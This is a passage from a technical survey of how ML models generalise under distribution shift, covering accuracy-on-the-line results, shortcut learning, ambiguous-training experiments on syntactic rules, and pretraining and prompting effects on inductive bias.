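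Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In Camelyon17, models decide whether a microscope image of a tissue patch contains a tumour, and the second test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone did not explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. On CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added independently to each pixel, R² was only 0.44. On the wildlife pictures, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so two models with the same held-out score could differ at new locations because of their pretraining.

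### Why the points fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such lines. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1 is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the distribution change, so that $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Putting the new values into the formula gives

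$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

Without the last term, every classifier would lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term is a classifier's distance from that line. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions.

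The held-out score predicts accuracy under a shift only if the shift has nothing to do with the classifiers' weights. When cows move from pasture to beach, the background changes, which hurts a classifier that relies on the background and hardly affects one that relies on shape, even if the two had the same held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A shortcut that some models use more than others can have the same effect without an adversary.

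### Ranking unequal models and equal ones

A nearly perfect line is compatible with the retraining studies, where the held-out score was often a poor guide to robustness, because a correlation depends on how much the models differ. Among BERT models that differed only in their seeds, for example, the held-out score's rank correlation with the HANS score was 0.07.

Suppose that a model's accuracy on the second test set equals its held-out accuracy minus a constant, plus a deviation of its own. Let these deviations have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and be unrelated to the held-out score. If the held-out scores have a standard deviation of $s$ points, the correlation between the two accuracies is

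$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 2^2}}.$$

The correlation is 0.98 in a survey of good and bad models with $s = 10$, and 0.05 in a set of retrained copies with $s = 0.1$. The line and the size of the deviations from it are the same in both cases, but the copies' held-out scores differ so little that the deviations account for almost all the differences in their other scores. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

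Under the same assumptions and with normally distributed deviations, a model that leads by $g$ points on the held-out test also leads on the second test with probability $\Phi(g/(2\sqrt{2}))$. This probability is more than 99.9% for a lead of 10 points, 64% for 1 point and 51% for 0.1 points. The held-out score can therefore rank models very well when their scores are far apart, but it barely predicts which of two models with nearly equal scores will do better on the second test.

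A high R² in a survey is therefore weak evidence against underspecification, and a low correlation between seeds is weak evidence for it. R² rises whenever researchers add very bad models to the plot, so the size of the deviations in percentage points is a better measure. If Miller and colleagues' conjecture holds for the new CIFAR-10 pictures, two models with equal held-out scores differ by at most 2 points on those pictures, which many developers could accept, whereas on Camelyon17 two such models can differ by 45 points.

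### When better scores go with worse results

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, looked at subpopulation shifts, in which the same kinds of input occur in new proportions. In one dataset, most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. In a typical setting, the majority combinations made up 90% of the training data and half of the second test set, so that

$$\text{acc}_{\text{old}} = 0.9\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{min}}, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{min}},$$

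where $a_{\text{maj}}$ and $a_{\text{min}}$ are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority. Take a model that gets 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority right. It scores 87% on the ordinary test and 75% on the second. Another model, which relies more on the background, gets 95% and 40%. Its ordinary score is higher, at 89.5%, but it gets only 67.5% on the second test.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In the datasets with a shortcut, majority and minority accuracy followed a curve that stayed bent after the probit transform. Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. In the datasets without a shortcut, the transform straightened the curve. To check that the shortcut was responsible, the team varied how well it predicted the label while keeping the number of pictures fixed, and the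 curve bent more as the shortcut became stronger.

Even the bent curves were narrow, so models with similar majority accuracy also had similar minority accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that different models learn much the same shortcuts, to varying degrees. If so, the models share the kind of inductive bias that repeated training cannot reveal.

Shared mistakes also distort forecasts of a model's accuracy on unlabeled new data. One forecasting method uses the rate at which pairs of models agree on the new data, and it works well when accuracy follows a line. Liang and colleagues found that it overestimates accuracy when there is a shortcut, because models that use the same shortcut agree on the same wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such forecasting methods, likewise reports that they failed on subpopulation shifts with strong shortcuts but not on those without.

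A shortcut alone does not necessarily reverse the relation between the two test scores. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world helped to predict what the image showed. With clean labels, the networks that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the second test. Sanyal and colleagues then added label noise with probability 0.5 and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Among these networks, those that did better on the ordinary test did worse on the second. Among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, the relation was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels.

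Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels. Suppose a linear classifier gives weight to $k$ such features, each weight has size at least $\tau$, and a shift pushes against them by at least $\gamma$ on (weighted) average. The classifier's output then moves by at least $k\tau\gamma$ in the wrong direction, and the answer flips once this exceeds the margin by which the classifier was right. More data can make this worse. In a simulation, larger training sets always raised the ordinary score, but when some labels were wrong they lowered accuracy after the shift, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used a noise rate of 0.5, which is extreme, and many developers stop training early, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

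### Whether the benchmarks contain a harmful shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the lines on popular benchmarks are not evidence that models rarely rely on shortcuts. If models often relied on cues that fail on the second test set, we would expect some gains in the ordinary score to reduce accuracy there. But the second test set may not make those cues fail. The paper derives conditions under which a shift reliably tests whether a model depends on a shortcut, and shows that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks do show a line, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful.

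This argument could become circular, because someone could dismiss any reassuring result by calling the benchmark misspecified. A line does show that harmful shortcuts had little effect on average accuracy on that test set. Whether the same is true where people will use the model depends on how well the test set represents that setting, which the line does not measure.

The average over a test set may also hide shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary scores do worse. They recorded which examples each of up to 4,200 models got right, then used an optimiser to find the subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with the ordinary score. They chose the subset using one group of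 models and tested it on another.

The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that was not in the training data, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The signs can differ because a large gain on the remaining images can outweigh a small decline on the subset. For example, if a better model loses 2 points on 77% of the images and gains 30 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by more than 5 points.

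The size of these subsets varied by dataset. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches, only 6% of the pictures formed a clearly negative subset. In Beery and colleagues' wildlife pictures, about a quarter did. The bobcats in that subset were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tended to be in the centre of the picture in daylight.

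The optimiser selects X-rays to produce a negative correlation, so finding one is weak evidence without controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. Mislabelled images are harder to rule out, because a better model is more likely to classify a mislabelled X-ray correctly and have its answer counted as an error. The selected X-rays differed medically from the full set, with some pleural conditions more common, which makes a real weakness plausible, but the negative correlation does not identify the cue that caused it.

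### Whether tests on other data agree with one another

A developer who doesn't trust the held-out score can use an out-of-distribution test instead. This helps most if a model that passes one such test is likely to pass others.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks often disagree about which training methods work best. They used published results for 22 methods, most of them meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples a model handles worst, such as cows on sand. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, was the second worst on the image benchmark NICO++. Scores on the two benchmarks varied by similar amounts, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement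 did not arise because one test had become so easy that the methods all scored about the same.

Bell and colleagues think that some of these benchmarks hardly measure reliance on shortcuts at all. To check, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. They then compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst group:

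$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks probably rank methods differently because they test different things. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with city and countryside backgrounds, and its $K$ was also 1.32.

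Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree best with others that have a similar $K$. ImageNetBG, which tests sensitivity to backgrounds, met none of them. Its groups differed by only 0.65 points, so it had no real worst group for a method to improve. For a new problem, they recommend relying on the benchmark with the most similar $K$. This is sensible, but calculating $K$ requires group labels, which a developer can supply only for a shortcut that somebody has already noticed.

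With language models, there is the further difficulty that a better model tends to do better on every test, which makes the tests look as if they agree. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this effect. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2, two families of open models with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or a similar collection called SNLI. At several points during fine-tuning, they tested each model on the collection it was learning from and on seven others, including HANS. For each of the seven, they estimated the accuracy $f(s)$ that one would expect from the ordinary score $s$ and calculated the deviation

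$$e = \text{accuracy on the other test} - f(s).$$

They then asked whether a model that did better than expected on one test also did better than expected on another. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, with no clear trend by model size, model family or training data.

Part of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on several of the tests, and there is little to correlate when a model is guessing. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model got 86.0% on MNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, so success on one out-of-distribution test does not guarantee success on another. Boglioni and colleagues studied only one kind of task and could not establish whether the models had seen the test sentences during pretraining.

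### What the individual answers add

The comparisons so far have reduced each test to an average, but a developer also has the model's answer to each example. Two models with the same average can get different examples wrong. Suppose a test of 10,000 pictures contains 100 with an animal on the wrong background and 100 others too blurred to show the animal's shape. A model that goes by background gets the first 100 wrong, and one that goes by shape gets the second 100 wrong. Both score 99%, but a developer can tell them apart by looking through their errors.

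Many ImageNet pictures don't help with such a comparison. Besides their 13 similar networks, Meding and colleagues compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. One had trained on repainted pictures to reduce its reliance on texture, another could use only small patches, and a third was CLIP. They found that 46.0% of the validation pictures were "trivial", meaning that all the models, or all but one, got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that all or all but one got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could separate the models. That is still over 21,000 pictures, so the ordinary test contains plenty of information about differences between models, but averaging the results into one score loses most of it.

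People can often tell which pictures are easy or hard for networks. When Meding and colleagues showed people one trivial and one impossible picture, participants identified the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the impossible group.

Difficulty scores on a few well-chosen examples can reveal a model's architecture. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 many times and scored each picture's difficulty in several ways, such as by its average loss during training. They borrowed a method that geneticists use to test variants one by one for a link to a disease, and tested whether each picture's difficulty differed more between architectures than between random seeds. They then fitted a simple classifier to tell two convolutional networks,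 VGG-16 and ResNet-20, apart by their scores on the eight pictures most sensitive to architecture. They fitted it on 20 runs, and for most types of score it made no mistakes on 20 other runs. Eight random pictures worked less reliably, and the eight least sensitive ones did no better than chance.

This shows that an architecture's inductive bias leaves a recognisable trace on ordinary pictures. But Kwok and colleagues scored training examples, and most of their scores summarise the course of training, which someone with only the finished model cannot observe. Scores for single examples also vary so much between runs that their ranking can still change considerably when the scores are averaged over five runs. And recognising a ResNet does not reveal which cues it uses. To predict how a model will handle cows at the beach from its errors on ordinary pictures, somebody would have to test many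 models on both kinds of picture and learn which error patterns go with which failures.

Examining individual answers helps less when the test contains few of the relevant inputs. An ordinary MNLI test of 9,815 sentence pairs would contain only six or seven on which word matching fails completely. If a model got all of them wrong, an attentive developer would have reason to suspect word matching and build something like HANS, but six or seven pairs are too few to measure how strongly the model relies on word matching.

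### Which conclusions a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a method from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify inferring a claim about a person from a test score. A conclusion is valid if it follows from the score and a set of stated assumptions, so anyone who draws it must provide evidence for those assumptions. Stronger conclusions require more assumptions. The table lists three types of conclusion and Freiesleben and Zezulka's assessment of each for ImageNet.

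| Conclusion from a score | What has to be true | Verdict for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The model will have this error rate on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, iid and numerous | Well supported, though researchers have reused the test set for years |
| It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and different measures of success agree | Supported for the ranking of models, but not for their error rates |
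| It will do as well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent the classes, and the measure reflects success | Plausible within limits, since about a fifth of the pictures have several reasonable labels |

The evidence on how well held-out scores rank models comes from surveys. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. In another study, 16 ImageNet models kept almost exactly the same order on other image tasks. Both studies compared models of different quality, so by the range-restriction calculation they give little support for using a tenth-of-a-point difference in score to rank two copies of one network.

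A model's test score shows that it recognises cows by their shape only if no rule based on something else could have earned the same score. A test with no cows on sand cannot meet this condition. A survey showing a straight line does not meet it either, because models that all go by the background would also fall on a line if the cows in the second test set were still standing on grass.

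## Training on data that two rules fit equally well

BERT learned to match words from MNLI, where that shortcut is usually right, so its mistakes could come from the data as much as from the learner. To separate the two, researchers build a training set whose labels favour neither rule. They choose two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, train only on examples where both give the correct label $y$, and test only on examples where they disagree:

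$$\text{training: } h_1(x) = h_2(x) = y \qquad\qquad \text{test: } h_1(x) \ne h_2(x).$$

The training labels fit both rules equally well, so a model's answers on test items where the rules disagree should show which rule the learner is biased toward. If there are only two possible labels, each of these answers fits exactly one rule, and a score near 50% means there is no clear bias toward either. The same design applies to agents whose training fits two goals equally well.

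Linguists call the design "poverty of the stimulus", after Noam Chomsky's argument about how children learn to ask questions. Chomsky claimed that children hardly ever hear the sentences that would show which of two rules is right. Yet they all learn the right one, so Chomsky concluded that they must have an innate preference for it. Other linguists dispute that those sentences are so rare. This dispute doesn't arise with a neural network, because researchers choose its training data.

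### Two ways to form a question

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions, so that "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" One possible rule moves the main clause's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. Linguists call this rule hierarchical because it depends on how words group into phrases and clauses. A linear rule, which depends only on word order, moves whichever auxiliary comes first. In every statement that the training set paired with a question, the main clause's auxiliary was also the first one.

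The rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". A model has to put one of the two auxiliaries at the front and should then delete it from its original position. If the model deletes at most one auxiliary and changes nothing else, six outputs are possible.

| Put at the front | Left out later | Output | Rule it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| do | do | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? | Main auxiliary |
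| do | don't | Do your zebras that dance do chuckle? | Neither |
| do | nothing | Do your zebras that don't dance do chuckle? | Neither |
| don't | don't | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | First auxiliary |
| don't | do | Don't your zebras that don't dance chuckle? | Neither |
| don't | nothing | Don't your zebras that don't dance do chuckle? | Neither |

Most networks rarely produced a complete sentence that fitted either rule, because they also cut sentences short and confused similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word. For most networks, that word was one of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so they could use nearly every answer. However, this method counted all three outputs that begin with "do" as following the main-auxiliary rule, when only one of them does.

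DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, scored both the first word and the whole output. An ordinary transformer usually put the main auxiliary first, but it gave a higher probability to the complete output produced by the first-auxiliary rule than to the one produced by the main-auxiliary rule. A good first-word score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the whole rule.

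### Which networks choose the main auxiliary

McCoy and colleagues mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. They compared SRN, GRU and LSTM recurrent units, with and without attention, which lets a network look back at the input while it produces the output. They also built networks that combine words in the order given by a parse tree, a diagram of how a sentence's words group together.

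A second task tested whether a preference for the main auxiliary reflected a general preference for hierarchical rules. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. For "My zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule, agreement with the subject, gives "swims", while agreement with the nearest noun gives "swim". The table shows how often each network followed the hierarchical rule, as a median over 100 training runs.

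| Network | Questions: main auxiliary first | Tense: verb agrees with its subject |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| SRN, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, parse marked with brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, same tree shape for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network, correct parse trees | 99% | 94% |

The tense task rules out a hierarchical bias in two of the recurrent networks, although the question task alone might have suggested one. Their preference for the main auxiliary must have come from something particular to the question task. For the SRN, it also depended heavily on the seed, with scores from 17% to 90%. Only the network with correct parse trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it needed those trees for both the input and the output.

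The tree network could also learn the linear rules. When McCoy and colleagues trained it on data that clearly supported one rule, it learned that rule, whether linear or hierarchical, and so did the plain GRU. The tree network's architecture therefore biased it toward hierarchical rules, but clear evidence in the training data overrode that bias.

### Transformers and the supposedly neutral sentences

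*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that transformers did best on ordinary test data but had a strong bias toward the linear rules. Later experiments got different results by changing the training objective. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks. A sequence-to-sequence objective penalises only errors in the output sentence, while a language-modelling objective also penalises errors in predicting the input sentence. Only language modelling consistently led to strong hierarchical generalisation.

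Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical grammar is often the simpler explanation of all the sentences together. In one case where a linear grammar explained the data better, the transformers did not generalise hierarchically. The team removed attention heads and found separate subnetworks for the two rules inside one trained model. Both subnetworks remained throughout training, even when the whole model mostly followed one rule. But they scored questions by the first word, so some of those models may have learned only part of the rule.

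In half of the training examples, the model only has to copy a statement instead of forming a question. Some of these statements, such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", have a clause that interrupts the main one, so that such sentences are not entirely new to the model at test time. Copying doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so one might expect these examples to favor neither rule.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the copied statements affect which rule a model learns. They kept the questions the same, changed the copied statements, and trained transformers with 50 seeds on each version. Every model scored 100% on the ordinary test. When no copied statement had an interrupting clause, none of the 50 models learned the main-auxiliary rule. When every copied statement had one, the models strongly favoured that rule. With a mixture, many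 runs switched back and forth between the rules during training. Runs that settled followed one rule completely, and with some mixtures, which rule they followed depended on the seed.

A training set can therefore favor one rule even when its labels fit both equally well. A transformer's preference for the main auxiliary comes partly from what it learned from the copied sentences. The preference is still an inductive bias, since another learner could have trained on the same sentences without acquiring it, but a researcher who reports it should also report what else was in the training data.

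DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the architecture by adding a stack to a small transformer. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits clauses that interrupt other clauses. Without parse trees, the version that did best on complete questions gave the exact question formed by moving the main auxiliary an average probability of 32%, compared with about 0% in most earlier work. It still favored the linear rule for tense, so by the two-task standard it had no general hierarchical bias either.

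### A rule that nobody had listed

A test on inputs where two rules disagree can still fail to separate one of them from a third. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examined an earlier experiment that trained networks on four strings of nine letters, such as aaaabaaaa, with the output b. The earlier researchers considered a hierarchical rule, which outputs the middle letter by treating the letters on either side as matching pairs, and a linear rule, which outputs the fifth letter. They overlooked a counting rule, which outputs the rarest letter in the string.

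| String | Middle letter | Fifth letter | Rarest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaab | a | b | b |

The earlier test used only strings like aabaa, with the odd letter in the middle, so the hierarchical and counting rules always gave the same answer. On that test, transformers appeared to prefer the hierarchical rule. Wilson and Frank also moved the odd letter to other positions and trained 100 networks of each type. On the new test, 79 of the transformers followed the counting rule on every string and none followed the hierarchical rule. Among the convolutional networks, 84 always chose the fifth letter.

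Wilson and Frank then made the training data more like language. With 40 strings of varying length, all 100 transformers counted. When short strings were also more common than long ones, as they are when a grammar repeatedly nests one phrase inside another, 95 transformers still counted, but convolutional and LSTM networks switched from mostly counting to mostly choosing the middle letter.

The cow example has the same problem. If a researcher lists only "go by shape" and "go by background", and tests only on cows on sand, a model that says "cow" when either cue fits will seem to go by shape. Adding camels on grass would reveal the mistake, because the model would call them cows. An unlisted rule is especially hard to notice when there are only two possible answers, since each of its answers matches one of the listed rules. In question formation, some of its outputs could match neither.

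These results don't contradict those of Ahuja and colleagues, because Wilson and Frank trained with a sequence-to-sequence objective on letters rather than English sentences. But a test supports the claim that a learner "prefers the hierarchical rule" only against the alternatives that the test could have distinguished from that rule.

### How pretraining changes the preference

The networks in all of these experiments started with random weights. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked what preferences a language model has after pretraining. They built MSGS, a collection of 20 ambiguous tasks that each pair one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence has an adjective. The surface features include whether the sentence contains "the"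 and whether it is in title case.

In one task, all training sentences labelled 1 have a main verb in "-ing" (the linguistic feature) and contain "the" (the surface feature), and those labelled 0 have neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two features. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb in "-ing" but no "the". The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. If the model answers 1 half the time and follows the linguistic feature on a share $a$ of the test sentences, the score is $2a - 1$, so 75% gives 0.5.

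Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion. They first checked whether each model could learn each feature from unambiguous data, and excluded the results of models that could not. Most models could, even after little pretraining, but on the ambiguous tasks only the public version followed the linguistic features with any regularity. Models therefore needed much more pretraining to favor these features than to detect them.

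The team also added a few disambiguating examples to the training data, in which the label followed the linguistic feature and contradicted the surface one. A model that learns to follow the linguistic feature from fewer of these examples has a weaker surface bias.

| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating examples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Still incomplete at 1% |
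| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly without any |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is ten sentences. The evidence for the change from 1 billion to 30 billion words comes from a single model, whose pretraining also included news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. The results also varied between features. Most models made little use of sentence length but strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features.

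More text usually also contains more evidence about grammar. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) varied this evidence while keeping the amount of text fixed in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. They trained small language models on 50 million tokens of one language and then on English. They filtered the English text to remove sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", in which the verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun. The first-language text either contained many such sentences or was filtered in the same way.

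When the first language was also English, the evidence raised accuracy on an agreement test from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. On a second, smaller test, the German evidence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the two stages separate vocabularies, the transfer failed even from English to English. The models carried over a weak preference for hierarchical agreement that depended on shared vocabulary, which would be unexpected if they had learned a general principle about language.

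### Ease of detection and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which of two features a fine-tuned model would use. They started from a puzzle about BERT. Researchers can recover who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, but after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT matches words instead of using this information.

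Their hypothesis is that the outcome depends on two quantities. *Extractability* is how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the pretrained model. Lovering and colleagues measure it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's value for each example to a receiver who learns to predict it along the way. A feature that the receiver learns quickly takes few bits. They then compare a shortcut $s$ with the target feature $t$, which always gives the right label:

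$$\text{relative extractability of the target} = \frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}.$$

*Evidence* is the share of training examples that contain the shortcut but not the target feature, so that following the shortcut gives the wrong label.

They first tested this with sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network did not use the shortcut once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. Another target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, and that target took about a thousand times as many bits as the shortcut. In that case, the network used the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

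To test pretrained language models, they built 20 pairs of features, each a target and a shortcut, for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The easier the target was to detect relative to the shortcut, the less evidence against the shortcut a model needed before it classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The rank correlation between relative ease of detection and evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In some pairs where the target was easier to detect, T5 used the target even though the training data never contradicted the shortcut.

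Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown that extractability causes the preference. They also measure extractability by training all of the model's weights to detect each feature separately, so the measurement is close to what it predicts. They found, roughly, that a model given both features uses the one it learns faster in separate training. A developer could still run the measurement before fine-tuning to check a suspected shortcut.

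The result also suggests why BERT matched words. Only about 0.07% of the pairs in MNLI contradict complete word matching, which is less than the smallest non-zero amount of evidence that either Warstadt and colleagues or Lovering and colleagues tried (0.1%). If detecting that two sentences share their words is easier than working out who did what to whom, we should expect BERT to learn the shortcut when so few pairs contradict it.

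### Learning from examples in a prompt

Ambiguity is hard to avoid with in-context learning, because the few examples in a prompt will fit many rules. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts with 16 examples. In one prompt, the positive reviews were all of films and the negative ones all of restaurants. Both versions then labelled new reviews by sentiment rather than by subject, which is probably what most users would want.

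The two versions of GPT-3 differed on MNLI, where the label could depend on whether the hypothesis followed from the premise or on a simpler feature. The original GPT-3 often used the simpler feature. The version further trained to follow instructions mostly did not, so Si and colleagues also tried to steer it towards that feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "fiction", added an instruction, or included eight disambiguating examples among the 16. The table shows how often the answers followed the simpler feature.

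| Simpler feature | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained | With label words | With an instruction | With eight disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 88% | 29% | 96% | 71% | 66% |
| Hypothesis contains a negation | 42% | 35% | 34% | 63% | 35% |
| Sentences share their words | 70% | 39% | 36% | 35% | 52% |

Changing two label words did more to make the model sort texts by genre than contradicting the other rule in half of the examples. Si and colleagues think that a prompt may work partly by helping the model recognise a task it has already learned, and sorting texts by genre is a more familiar task than checking for shared words. In MSGS, by contrast, disambiguating examples were often enough when they made up 1% of the training data. That was 100 sentences out of 10,000, while half of a 16-example prompt is only eight examples, so prompts may have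 had less effect because they contained less evidence. Si and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2023, and current models may respond to instructions differently.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters the same strings from an artificial grammar, either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt. Most models were better at telling new strings that followed the grammar from strings with a single error after fine-tuning than when given the examples in a prompt. With enough examples, all the models did this almost perfectly after fine-tuning, but they varied widely in how well they learned from the prompt.

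Ghosh and colleagues also compared the inductive biases of fine-tuning and prompting, though they do not use the term to mean a choice between two rules. They measured the loss on each test string after each method and correlated the two sets of losses. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. A positive correlation is weak evidence of a shared preference, because both methods start from the same pretrained model and some strings may be hard for any learner. The decline suggests the two methods learn the language in increasingly different ways, but it does not show which rules either favours.

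### Linzen's critique of standard evaluation

If pretraining can turn a surface bias into a linguistic one, comparing two architectures means little unless both had the same pretraining data. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) made this objection to the then-standard way of comparing language models, in which researchers pretrained a model on as much text as they liked, fine-tuned it on a task, and tested it on data from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data.

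BERT trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018, and T5 on about 130 billion a year later. T5 scored more than 20 points higher on a popular language benchmark, though the two models differed mainly in scale. By Linzen's estimate, a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A design that learned well from that amount could still score below T5 on such a benchmark, and nobody would notice its advantage. A model can also earn a high score by learning quirks of the dataset. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often just added "not", for example, so models learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

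Linzen proposed a leaderboard with these features:

- standard pretraining corpora of moderate size, some below 100 million words
- separate training and testing in several languages
- text combined with images or other input, to measure how much that helps
- tests written by experts to capture how the task should be done, with no fine-tuning on the test's own data
- credit for learning a task from few examples
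- results for each task and each grammatical phenomenon

Later studies of small models took up several of these ideas. Warstadt and colleagues compared models pretrained on fixed amounts of text. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models on corpora of 50 million tokens each and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ only in their grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite work in which models trained on speech addressed to children, as Linzen had suggested, did not learn the hierarchical rule, and other work in which adding images could affect whether a model learned it.

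Comparisons of larger models often still have the problem that Linzen described. Ghosh and colleagues studied 18 models from six families with different pretraining data. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned from prompts better than a 12-billion-parameter one, and they suggest that different pretraining may be the reason. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

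### From constructed ties to natural data

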